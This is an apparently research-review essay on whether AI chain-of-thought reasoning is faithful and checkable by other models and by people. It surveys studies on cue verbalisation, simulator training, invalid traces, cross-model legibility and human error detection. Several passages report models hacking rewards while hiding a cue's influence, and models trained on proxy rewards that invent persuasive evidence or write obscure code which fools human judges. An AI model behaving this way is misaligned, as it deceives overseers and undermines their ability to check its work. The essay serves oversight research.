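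Verbalisation fine-tuning, by contrast, teaches the model to report the cue's influence without trying to change that influence. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had a stronger model edit reasoning traces to acknowledge the cue, then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to imitate them. They trained on two kinds of cue and held out five others. All the questions came from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, so the experiment tested new cues but not new subjects.

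When a held-out cue influenced its answer, the model acknowledged this in 8% of cases before this training and 43% after it. Turpin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following cues to wrong answers, simulating a faulty reward that a model learns to exploit. The acknowledgement rate rose to 94%. Only 6% of the model's answers exploited the reward without acknowledging the cue, compared with 88% for a model without the fine-tuning and 99% for one first trained to ignore cues by the method of Chua and colleagues.

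The reinforcement learning included all five cues, so the 94% is not a result for unseen cues. A separate run left three cues out of both training stages. For these, the admission rate was 74%, and unadmitted cheating made up 15% of answers, compared with 63% without the fine-tuning. That is still a large difference, but Turpin and colleagues describe the held-out cues as fairly similar to the ones in training. By the end, the model was also claiming to be influenced almost every time, so its admissions did little to help a reader identify which answers to distrust.

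### Letting a simulator judge the explanation

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, guard against such blanket admissions by rewarding traces that enable correct predictions. A separate model, the simulator, sees a question containing a cue, along with the model's trace and answer, and predicts what the model would answer without the cue. A trace leads to a wrong prediction if it hides the cue's influence or claims an influence the cue did not have. When a trace fails this test, the model rewrites it, and training makes the successful rewrites more likely and the failures less likely.

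Hase and Potts score the results by taking the geometric mean of the proportion of influenced answers that the simulator flags and the proportion of uninfluenced answers that it clears, so a simulator that flagged everything would score zero. They held cues out of training in one test and whole question sets in another. With six held-out cues, a large Qwen model's score on MMLU rose from 35% to 70%.

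To test new question sets, they trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on MMLU alone. Its score on MMLU rose from 51% to 79%. On question sets it had not trained on, its score rose from 55% to 90% for school science, from 36% to 64% for everyday moral dilemmas, and from 25% to 72% for medical board exams. The gain on medical questions was larger than the gain on MMLU, so changing the subject did no visible harm. This is the clearest success on new subjects in any of these studies. However, every test used the same format, in which the model had to report on a cue inserted into a multiple-choice question.

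Hase and Potts also trained models using altered versions of the whole question, such as asking for the least likely outcome instead of the most likely. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and not at all on MMLU. Skill with cues did not transfer to these altered questions, or vice versa.

Training also failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt that labels an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained a model on four such cues and tested it on new questions with the same four. The model fitted its training examples perfectly, but its score on the new questions rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that argue in favour of an answer. A model can evidently learn to produce the right explanation for every training question without learning to do so for new questions of the same type.

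Hase and Potts report a variation in which the model saw the question without the cue. To help the simulator, the model had to explain in its trace how it would react to a cue that might appear later. It could only guess which cue to discuss, and a wrong guess did not help the simulator. They suggest that the method works less well when the model cannot tell what needs explaining. The same difficulty may arise with checkable solutions on a new subject. To explain a tenancy agreement, for example, the model would have to predict which of its interpretations of the clauses a reader is likely to doubt.

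Hase and Potts suggest that rewarding a monitor's accuracy directly may have given weak results because the model learns only that its last explanation failed, without seeing a good one. Their full method provides a good example by rewriting the trace. They compared it with reinforcement learning on the simulator's verdicts alone, without rewriting. On cues absent from training, the full method reached 81%, while reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%. Reinforcement learning also took more than ten hours to reach a level that the full method reached in two, and it lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187. In a comparison using MMLU, the full method gained 27 points, against 5 for verbalisation fine-tuning.

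Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover with a verifier's scores and no rewritten examples. Examples of good explanations might help checkability carry over further than scores alone if the comparison with cues applies to worked solutions, but nobody has tested whether it does.

### Harder problems of the same kind

A task can also lie outside the training set because it is longer or harder than the training tasks, even if its subject and format are the same. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They used iGSM, a generator of artificial school problems that records which quantities each step should use, so a program can check every line of a trace as well as the final answer. They trained small models, about the size of the 2019 model GPT-2, to imitate valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, and tested them on problems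 of up to 23.

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (the hardest in training) | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The shares in the last column are calculated from correct answers only. At the edge of the training range, almost all correct answers came with a valid derivation. With eight more operations, nearly a third of the correct answers came with a derivation that did not support them. Training for twice as long did not change this.

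Luck explains part of the increase. All the arithmetic in these problems wraps round at 23, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12, and anything multiplied by zero is zero, so always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. On 2,470 of the problems with 23 operations, the model did not give both a correct answer and a valid trace. It still answered 750 of these (30%) correctly, about twice the rate from always answering zero.

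Of those 750 invalid traces, 384 were well formed and contained no faulty arithmetic, which should worry a checker. In 377 of the 384, a step used the wrong quantity. Puduppully and colleagues give an example with salt marshes. Each marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. The organs per manatee are 21 + 18, which wraps round to 16. A trace that added the number of manatees in a marsh to 18 would also get 16. A reader who checked only the calculations would approve it, because the mistake shows only when the reader goes back to the problem and checks what each number stands for.

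A model's accuracy is a poor indicator of whether its reasoning will pass the checking program. Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on traces whose opening sentences they had scrambled into an unreadable block. With about a tenth of the sentences scrambled, the program rejected every trace the model wrote, but the model still answered 60.1% of the 23-operation problems correctly, slightly more than the model trained on clean traces.

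These models are tiny and learned by imitation rather than from a verifier's rewards, so the percentages are weak evidence about larger systems. But correct answers reached by invalid reasoning would affect any checkability training that labels solutions by the final answer alone, as Kirchner and colleagues' does. On problems like the hardest ones here, almost a third of the solutions labelled "correct" would contain invalid reasoning, and a verifier trained on those labels would learn to accept it.

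## Whether reasoning that one model can follow is clear to other models

Researchers can test whether reasoning is clear to different readers without involving people, by giving one model's reasoning to several others. If reasoning that helps one weak model often confuses another, there is little reason to expect it to help a person, who differs from both models far more than they differ from each other. If several models can follow the reasoning, that is weaker evidence that people can too, because language models have similar designs and learn from much the same text, so they may share abilities and blind spots that people don't have.

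### Finishing another model's reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues had 12 open reasoning models answer the same 7,033 questions, which produced 84,396 traces. The questions came from MATH (competition math problems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and logic puzzles in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers cut each trace that reached the right answer into a series of partial traces, each three sentences longer than the last. Two weak models, Phi-3-Mini with 3.8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, continued each partial trace and gave an answer.

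The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the weak readers' average accuracy along the trace:

transfer utility = (1/n) × Σ a(x),

where a(x) is their accuracy after seeing the first x% of a trace and *n* is the number of points measured. Roytburg and colleagues used 50 points, but five are enough for an example with invented figures.

| Share of the trace shown | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Transfer utility |
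|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' accuracy with model A's traces | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 52% |
| Readers' accuracy with model B's traces | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 90% | 28% |

With the complete trace, readers do equally well with both models. Model A scores higher because its working is useful long before the end.

A trace can also score well without explaining anything. If a solution to the problem about Shawna's father opened with the answer, 45, a weak reader could answer correctly at every point, and the trace would score 100%. A second score therefore measures how evenly the readers' first correct answers are spread along the traces. With five points, it is 1 if a fifth of the first correct answers come at each point and 0 if they all come at the same one. Models that did well on the first score tended to do badly on the second, with a correlation of −0.51.

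### How far the readers agree

The two weak readers ranked the 12 models in nearly the same order. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, their agreement averaged 0.90, ranging from 0.80 on MATH to 0.96 on GPQA. In smaller tests with stronger readers, including one with 70 billion parameters, agreement with Phi was between 0.74 and 0.93.

These rankings compare how helpfully models write on average, so two readers can agree on them and still disagree about which of a model's solutions are clear. A checker has to judge solutions one at a time. The same text also helped the readers to different degrees. On MATH, Phi's average accuracy along the traces was 53%, while Llama's was 36%.

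Reader models also did somewhat better with reasoning from models in the same family. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model replaced Phi as the reader, models built on Qwen rose in the rankings by an average of two places on MATH, one on GPQA and half a place on the LSAT. A trace may be easy for a model to continue partly because the two models share a family style, which would not help a person.

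Rankings of the 12 models by how much their traces help weak readers were fairly stable across subjects, with an average agreement of 0.81 between pairs of datasets. Rankings by accuracy agreed much less, at 0.48. Helpfulness to weak readers therefore seems to be a more general trait than accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for carry-over to new tasks, although all 12 models had trained on many subjects.

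Roytburg and colleagues also report that the most accurate models rank lowest for transfer utility, but their rankings only partly support this. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate at 81%, came 11th of 12. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models, came first and third. The reported correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is −0.39. Its interval, −0.42 to −0.36, accounts for chance variation among traces but not for the choice of models. The correlation also pools 36 combinations of model and dataset, so differences between the datasets may contribute to it. The correlation calculated from the 12 models' overall rankings is only about −0.17.

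Length is more strongly related to the score (0.68). After Roytburg and colleagues removed the part of each score that length could predict, the new ranking still resembled the original on the LSAT (0.80), but much less on MATH (0.41) and GPQA (0.44).

### Why several readers succeed with the same trace

Models that read the same reasoning may agree simply because they can all copy its answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by cutting reasoning traces from three stronger models into ten parts and giving four weaker models progressively more of each trace. With complete traces, the weaker models scored within half a percentage point of the stronger ones on competition mathematics and general exam questions, and within four points on logic grids. On its own, the smallest of the weaker models could solve only about 16% of the mathematics problems.

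When the readers had to answer the mathematics problems without reasoning further, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the right answer appeared in the trace, which means they were copying it. When they could continue the reasoning, 88% of their first correct answers came before it appeared. In 494 such cases where the reader could not solve the problem alone, an AI rater judged that the partial trace had supplied a general approach about half the time and concrete intermediate results the other half.

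On the general exam, the readers often needed neither kind of help. Even when they had to answer immediately, 64% of their first correct answers came before the trace had stated the answer. Their accuracy already differed before they saw any of the trace, and Cheng and colleagues attribute much of their success to prior knowledge. A reader that can answer without the trace can make an unnecessary trace look clear.

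Since Roytburg and colleagues let their readers continue reasoning, copying should explain less of their result. To check, they discarded every partial trace in which they detected the correct answer and ranked the models again. Agreement between the new and original rankings was 0.92 on the LSAT, 0.87 on MATH and 0.61 on GPQA. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell the most, from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA, because much of its apparent helpfulness came from revealing the answer early.

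### From continuing a trace to checking it

Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether complete traces were correct, because a model that continues a trace can correct a mistake without reporting it, while a checker has to notice it. Some of the wrong traces contained mistakes made by the models that wrote them. In others, a larger model had planted an error and carried it through to the answer.

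Phi solved only 21% of the mathematics problems unaided, but its balanced accuracy as a checker was 87% on planted errors and 79% on natural ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of wrong traces it flagged with the share of its flags that were right, tended to be higher for writers with higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.85 for planted errors and 0.81 for natural ones. Phi flagged 81% of DeepSeek-R1's naturally wrong traces but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's, though the two models had not failed on exactly the same problems.

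On the LSAT puzzles with planted errors, Phi raised fewer false alarms relative to correct flags when it checked writers with high transfer utility, but it did not catch more of the errors. On GPQA, no relationship with transfer utility remained after correcting for length. Phi's balanced accuracy there was barely better than chance, at 57% on planted errors and 54% on natural ones. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that checking graduate-level science requires background facts that a reader cannot work out from the trace.

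Models that agreed on which traces were easy to continue did not necessarily agree when checking them. The small Llama model ranked the writers much as Phi did, but it did no better than guessing when it checked mathematics. On planted errors, its F1 score was *lower* for writers with high transfer utility (a correlation of −0.61). A reader needs some minimum of skill before clear writing helps it find mistakes. Similarly, Kirchner and colleagues found that their smallest verifier was of no use in training.

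Reward models do not seem to favor this kind of helpfulness. Roytburg and colleagues took 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved and had three publicly available reward models score the traces. Trace by trace, the correlation of those scores with transfer utility ranged from −0.09 to 0.02. Training a model to raise such scores would do little to encourage reasoning that weaker models can follow.

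### Agreement on wrong answers

A trace can also lead different models to the same wrong answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave traces to five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their main test used 100 questions that ask for a clinical value, such as a risk score, based on a patient's notes. Another model first removed any sentences that stated the answer from the traces. When models shared a trace, pairs of them gave the same answer 66% of the time, up from 25%. On a second test, where models had to infer an instruction from examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

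Accuracy on the medical questions rose much less. The five models averaged 29% with no trace, and no shared trace brought the average above 41%. Two models cannot both be right more often than their average accuracy, so pairs of models agreed on the correct answer in at most 41% of comparisons. They agreed in 66% of comparisons overall, so they must have agreed on a wrong answer in at least a quarter of all comparisons.

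A stronger model could also follow a bad trace to a wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B answered 45% of the medical questions correctly with no trace but only 24% with one from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model likewise followed the reasoning when it read a trace from the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, and its accuracy rose from 10% to 34%.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem when they used agreement between readers as a signal to stop reading. On competition mathematics, they gave four readers growing portions of a trace, made them answer immediately, and took the first answer on which all four agreed. These answers were about 12 percentage points less accurate than those of the model that wrote the trace. With two readers, the loss was 27 points. Waiting until the four readers agreed on the same answer at two points in a row removed the loss, mainly because by then the trace had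 usually stated the right answer.

### What people thought of the shared traces

Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate four kinds of trace for ten of the medical problems. Two kinds came from single models, GPT-OSS-20B and the 32-billion-parameter DAPO-Qwen. For the other two, a pair of models proposed each next sentence and a third model chose the one that was least surprising according to its own predictions. Each participant saw five examples and rated the clarity of the steps, how easily the answer followed from them, and their confidence that they had understood. They also ranked the four kinds from most to least understandable.

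The traces that produced more agreement between models got higher ratings, and agreement predicted the ratings better than accuracy did. On the five-point clarity scale, the best-rated combination scored 1.58 points higher than GPT-OSS-20B, and DAPO-Qwen scored 1.16 points higher.

There were only four kinds of trace, so almost any other difference between them could explain the pattern. For example, Pal and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at its lowest reasoning setting, so its traces may have been too terse. Although participants rated those traces poorly, they were at least as useful to other models as the traces from DAPO-Qwen, giving an average accuracy of 39% compared with 38%. The participants were not asked to calculate a value or find a mistake, because many lacked the medical knowledge to do so. Their ratings are evidence only that people and models may find similar texts easy to follow.

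### What training on answers does for other readers

Pal and colleagues trained two small models on the medical questions, rewarding correct answers, then gave the models' reasoning traces to the same five readers.

| Model that wrote the traces | Its own accuracy | Readers' agreement | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 11% → 18% | 11% → 39% | 30% → 29% |
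| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 12% → 45% | 25% → 46% | 25% → 44% |

Both models' traces produced much more agreement after training, but only Llama's made the readers more accurate. Before training, the readers were right 30% of the time with traces from a DeepSeek model that was itself right 11% of the time, so they must often have found the answer despite the trace. After training, DeepSeek's traces influenced the readers' answers more but did not make them right more often.

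Even if answer-only training makes reasoning clearer to other models, as these results might suggest, the effect may not last. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through such training on mathematics, and at each stage had a smaller model finish its partial reasoning traces. Late in training, the smaller model's accuracy clearly fell, while the larger model's accuracy held steady.

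Sullivan and Koller (2026, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*) compared answer-only training with training to imitate human-written solutions. They used three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a public dataset of grade-school problems, and repeated each kind of training five times. Three other small models then read progressively longer portions of each trained model's solutions, without seeing the problem, and guessed which answer the trained model would give. A guess counted as right if it matched that model's answer, even if the answer was wrong, so the test measured whether the readers could follow the reasoning, not whether they could check it.

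Sullivan and Koller's summary measure is negative when solutions from answer-only training are harder to follow than those from imitation. It was −0.24 for Llama and −0.17 for Gemma, but 0.02 for Qwen. The gap for Llama and Gemma remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy.

In a test of what the paper calls self-legibility, the readers were copies of the same starting model, trained the same way but with different random choices. Llama and Gemma copies trained on answers were worse at reading each other's solutions than copies trained by imitation (−0.17 and −0.09). Each training run apparently developed its own habits, so even a copy trained the same way as the writer may be a poor reader. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since the imitation-trained copies had all learned from the same human solutions.

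Qwen was again the exception, with a self-legibility figure of 0.56 in favour of answer-only training. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to Qwen already knowing how to solve many of the problems. Before training, it often gave the right answer and then went on to write new questions, so about two-thirds of its measured gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn new behaviour, and Sullivan and Koller argue that new ways of writing came with it. This explanation is plausible but not established, since it rests on three models and one dataset. They also compared two kinds of training, rather than each model before and after training, so the drift is relative to imitation.

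### Whether drift is the price of accuracy

Sullivan and Koller also prove that answer-only training sets no limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas imitation keeps the drift below a fixed limit. This is because answer-only rewards don't depend on wording, as in the garbled 45 example, while imitation penalises departures from human examples.

A further theorem has a more worrying conclusion, that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn. Sullivan and Koller take it to mean that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning as models improve. But it depends heavily on how they define drift. For each problem, they add up

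p_human × ln(p_human / p_model)

over every combination of working and answer, where the two probabilities are those with which people and the model would write it.

Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, and the model's working for any given answer reads exactly like theirs. If the model is right 99% of the time, its drift is 0.14. If it is right 99.99% of the time, its drift is 0.60, and if it is never wrong, its drift is infinite. All of this drift comes from the model making fewer mistakes than people do, not from any change in wording.

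Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept to human-like working would attach right answers to wrong arguments, and so use the words in a new sense. That need not follow if the model writes correct arguments, which are rare on these problems, more often than people do. The theorem therefore does not show that clear reasoning must reduce accuracy. Yu and colleagues' puzzle experiment is evidence against such a general rule, because self-sufficient reasoning hardly reduced accuracy there.

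### Training with one reader and testing with another

Most of these experiments compare existing models or the effects of ordinary training. They can show whether readers agree about text from models that weren't trained to write for them. A model trained to write for one reader could learn that reader's quirks, and the agreement might then disappear.

Lee and colleagues did train a model this way. After the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a solution, they cut it at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gave the first part to a frozen 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The larger model received 1 point if the smaller model then reached the right answer, but only 0.1 for reaching the right answer itself. Training used 3,000 competition problems.

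Training for legibility did not lower this writer's average accuracy. It solved 77.0% of held-out problems from the same collection, against 76.2% with answer-only training. It also did better on grade-school problems (92.0% against 89.4%) and graduate-level science (34.8% against 33.0%), neither of which it trained on. But when Lee and colleagues repeated the method with a Llama writer and a Llama reader, accuracy on the held-out competition problems was 45.0%, against 50.0% with answer-only training.

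The Qwen writer's accuracy also depended on which model was the reader during training. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama reader, accuracy was 74.0%, lower than with training on answers alone. With a Qwen reader half that size, it was 77.6%. The better result with a reader from the writer's own model family fits the family advantage that Roytburg and colleagues found.

Lee and colleagues trained a Qwen writer with a reward from a separate reader model. Wherever they cut the writer's solutions, a reader could finish them more often than after answer-only training. However, that reader was the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had supplied the reward. The researchers also varied the reader during training, but then compared the writers' own accuracy, which cannot show whether a solution written for a Qwen reader is any easier for a Llama reader to continue. Anwar and colleagues did test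 their trained model's traces on unfamiliar AI monitors, with good results, but their reward had not come from a separate reader.

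## Whether people find errors or only find the reasoning clear

Researchers have tested written reasoning on people by asking them whether it is clear, whether they can tell what the model did or will answer, or whether the answer is right. Only the last question measures auditability directly. For example, OpenAI's misleading solution to the problem about Shawna's father gives 5 times 9 as 36. A careless reader could call the solution perfectly clear and correctly predict that the model will answer 36, but still accept the wrong answer.

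### What ratings of clarity leave out

The 15 researchers who rated traces for Pal and colleagues took only the first test. So did the participants of Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, who read answers to questions about which events in a passage overlapped in time. Each person saw one of four kinds of reasoning:

- DeepSeek-R1's own traces;
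- summaries of those traces, in under 100 words, by GPT-4o-mini;
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after the fact;
- traces from a program that picks out the facts that settle the question.

There were 25 people for each kind, and each rated five examples on a five-point scale. When asked whether they could follow every step without confusion, they gave R1's traces 3.46, the explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. R1's traces also scored 4.65 for mental demand, against 2.31 for the program's. (The paper calls these figures medians, but whole-number ratings would not have a median of 3.46, so they are probably averages.)

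Bhambri and colleagues then trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to imitate each kind of reasoning. R1's traces, which were the hardest for people to read, produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The program's traces were the least useful of the four kinds for training. Developers who choose training data only for accuracy may therefore end up with models whose reasoning is hard to read, though learning by imitation is different from learning to satisfy a verifier.

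Such scores are weak evidence about checking, because a short, tidy text can seem more complete than the longer text it summarizes. When participants rated whether the reasoning was free of major gaps, they gave R1's full traces 3.33 and the summaries 4.54, although the summaries were made from those same traces and left out most of the text.

Better presentation can improve understanding as well as ratings. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used a language model to divide R1's traces into labelled phases with summaries, then displayed them as nested blocks or as a timeline. Eighteen people each worked through three problems, one with blocks, one with a timeline and one with plain text. Their descriptions of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with either layout and 1 with plain text. They found the timeline significantly easier than plain text, but were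 not significantly faster with either layout. With the timeline, only 8 people correctly located the point where the model became confident, compared with 11 with plain text and 13 with blocks.

Judgements of the final answer were about equally accurate in all three formats, with 17 of 18 correct for plain text and for the blocks, and 16 for the timeline. The problems were easy, which left little room for improvement. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total, which a reader can check without opening the trace.

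In Schröppel's experiment, 80 participants each judged two right and two wrong solutions to school problems, either in ordinary form or in the structured format that readers rated easier and more useful. They judged 62% of the structured solutions correctly and 68% of the ordinary ones, a difference that was not significant. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the format's benefit, since the structured solutions were about three times as long.

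The study does not separately report how often people accepted wrong solutions, but its other figures set limits on the rate. Only 13 of the 37 people with the structured format ever correctly recognised a mistake. Even if all 13 caught both of their wrong solutions, the group rejected only 26 of 74 and accepted at least 65%. The 43 people with the ordinary format got about 117 of 172 judgements right. At most 86 of those were correct solutions that they accepted, so they rejected at least 31 of the 86 wrong ones and accepted at most 64%. In this sample, then, people accepted wrong solutions at least slightly more often with the format they found easier, though chance could explain the difference.

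### What an explanation does to acceptance

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. They recruited high-school graduates to judge R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The graduates knew the vocabulary of mathematics, physics and chemistry but could rarely solve the problems, so their position was closer to that of someone checking a stronger model than was that of the 75 people who judged school arithmetic for Kirchner and colleagues. Each condition had 25 people, who each judged four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for every correct verdict.

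| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| R1's full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People who saw the trace therefore told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw the two-sided explanation. These results are more favourable to traces than the paper's conclusion, which is that traces persuade without informing and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The two-sided explanation had the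 lowest rate of false acceptance, but each rate rests on about 100 judgements, so a 7-point gap between two of them could easily be chance. It is more worrying that people who saw the full trace still accepted 54% of the model's wrong answers.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They called the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83% of responses, although a separate model had written it after the AI had answered. They called the full trace helpful least often, in 56.5% of responses. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their verdicts were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their verdicts were right. Feeling helped was therefore associated with agreement and, if anything, with worse judgement. It may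 not have caused the agreement, since people who already believe an answer may be readier to call its explanation helpful.

The value of a trace also seemed to depend on what the reader already knew. On problems that participants said they could not solve, their accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. On problems they said they could answer immediately, it was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. The second comparison is weak evidence because Palod and colleagues had chosen participants who would rarely be able to answer immediately. But it is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that undergraduates judged competition answers no better when they could see the working.

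### The errors that readers miss

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice errors planted in reasoning. Each of 800 crowd workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, read a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and answered whether that reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They reported an error in 69.0% of the cases with a planted contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the cases with no planted error.

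The question's wording may partly explain the low rate for missing steps, since a reader can notice that an argument skips something without calling it a factual or logical error. But when Park and colleagues gave AI models the same task, the models also caught contradictions and inventions far more reliably than omissions. Omissions were also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models.

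This example shows a weakness that machine checkers and people share. If a verifier overlooks missing steps, training doesn't reward the prover for including them, and the person who later reads the solution is likely to overlook them too. Kim and Lee's translator dropped the final addition from the library problem, which shows that checkability training can produce such gaps.

Confident wording, such as "definitely" and "obvious", also cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. Readers' agreement with the verdict and their stated trust in the system hardly changed, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown the effect.

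Park and colleagues also found that readers who reported more trust tended to report fewer errors (a correlation of −0.45), which they treat as a sign of uncritical trust. But good judgement would also produce some of this correlation, because readers who find a mistake should trust the system less. The detection rates are better evidence of a problem.

### Training on human approval

People's weaknesses matter more when training rewards a model for exploiting them. The main historical example is an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with rewards meant to stand in for human approval.

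One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. The other model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. False approval in the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the rise.

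| Task and source of the reward | Judges' overall error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Long texts, human verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Long texts, general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the judges in the first row did worse than chance. The student programmers were the closest to experts of all the checkers in this section, but training the model made them much more likely to approve a faulty program. They kept trying, spending slightly longer on each program after the model was trained (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

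The models convinced people in different ways in each task. On the long texts, the model learned to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics, and to argue consistently for one answer instead of drifting between two as before. On programming, it wrote more tangled code, so the judges relied on their own tests instead of reading it. One faulty program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

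The programming reward was automated. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. In all three cases, the judges in the final study had played no part in the training. The ability to satisfy a flawed checker carried over to them, which is the opposite of what checkability training is for.

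Unlike Wen and colleagues' training, checkability training uses a main reward that also depends on correctness, and it trains each new verifier on a misleading prover's solutions. Wen and colleagues' rewards stayed fixed, and their training had no such prover. The verifier in checkability training also learns from answer keys instead of human approval, which should make it less likely to pick up human tastes.

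Wen and colleagues tested the first of these differences by rewarding their models for actual correctness. On 160 of the original 250 questions, false approval rose much less than it had with the stand-in rewards. The model's arguments about the long texts were generally unconvincing, and judges often chose "unsure". On programming, judges became more confident, and their confidence tracked correctness better. So the flawed reward probably caused most of the earlier rise in false approval. But a correct reward does not guarantee legible reasoning. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only on answers, it became much harder for people to judge.

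These differences largely answer the worry for tasks with an answer key. They are less reassuring for tasks without one, where training on the verifier's score alone would resemble Wen and colleagues' experiment. The misleading prover is also a limited safeguard, because it is not rewarded for arguments that fool people but not the verifier. Nobody seems to have tried both kinds of training on the same tasks with the same human judges, which would show how much protection the misleading prover adds.

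### A machine in place of human readers

Human studies are slow, so Emmons and colleagues wrote instructions for a language model to score traces instead. The rater scores each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. A legibility score of 0 means the trace is unintelligible or in a different language from the question, and 4 means a person could follow all of it. A coverage score of 0 means the trace contains none of the necessary reasoning, and 4 means a person could get from the question to the rated model's answer by adding at most trivial steps.

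Their instructions include sample scores for a question about the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A trace that contains only the statement that the model must compute the square root of 25 gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't show where the 25 comes from. A complete derivation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if the question was in English. Another trace correctly derives 5, then switches to 2.92 based on an invented law of triangles. That trace gets 4 for both if the model's final answer is still 5.

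The last example follows from the scale's purpose, which is to find out whether the reasoning the model needed is visible somewhere. For the same reason, Emmons and colleagues score only traces that led to correct answers, so confusion on problems the model can't solve doesn't lower the scores. As a result, the scale can't show whether a reader would reject a wrong answer.

They checked the rater in two stages. First they damaged a good solution to a chemistry problem by hand, replacing explanations with flowery language or nonsense, or deleting parts of the derivation. The rater's scores matched their expectations, but they had revised its instructions using these same examples, so the match is not independent evidence. They then automatically damaged traces from hard science and general knowledge questions. Putting the text into code or a fictional language cut legibility from nearly 100%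 of the maximum to between 0 and 50%. Deleting paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage but often left legibility intact.

These checks show that the rater detects severe damage of the right kind, but not that its scores match those of human readers, because Emmons and colleagues did not have people score the same traces. There is some reason to doubt a close match. The rater gave DeepSeek-R1's traces 99.2% for legibility and 98.1% for coverage, while the participants of Bhambri and colleagues found R1's traces the hardest to follow of the four kinds they compared. Both results can be right, because the questions were different and the automatic scale is designed to ignore long-windedness. But a nearly perfect score from the rater evidently does not mean that people find a trace easy to read.

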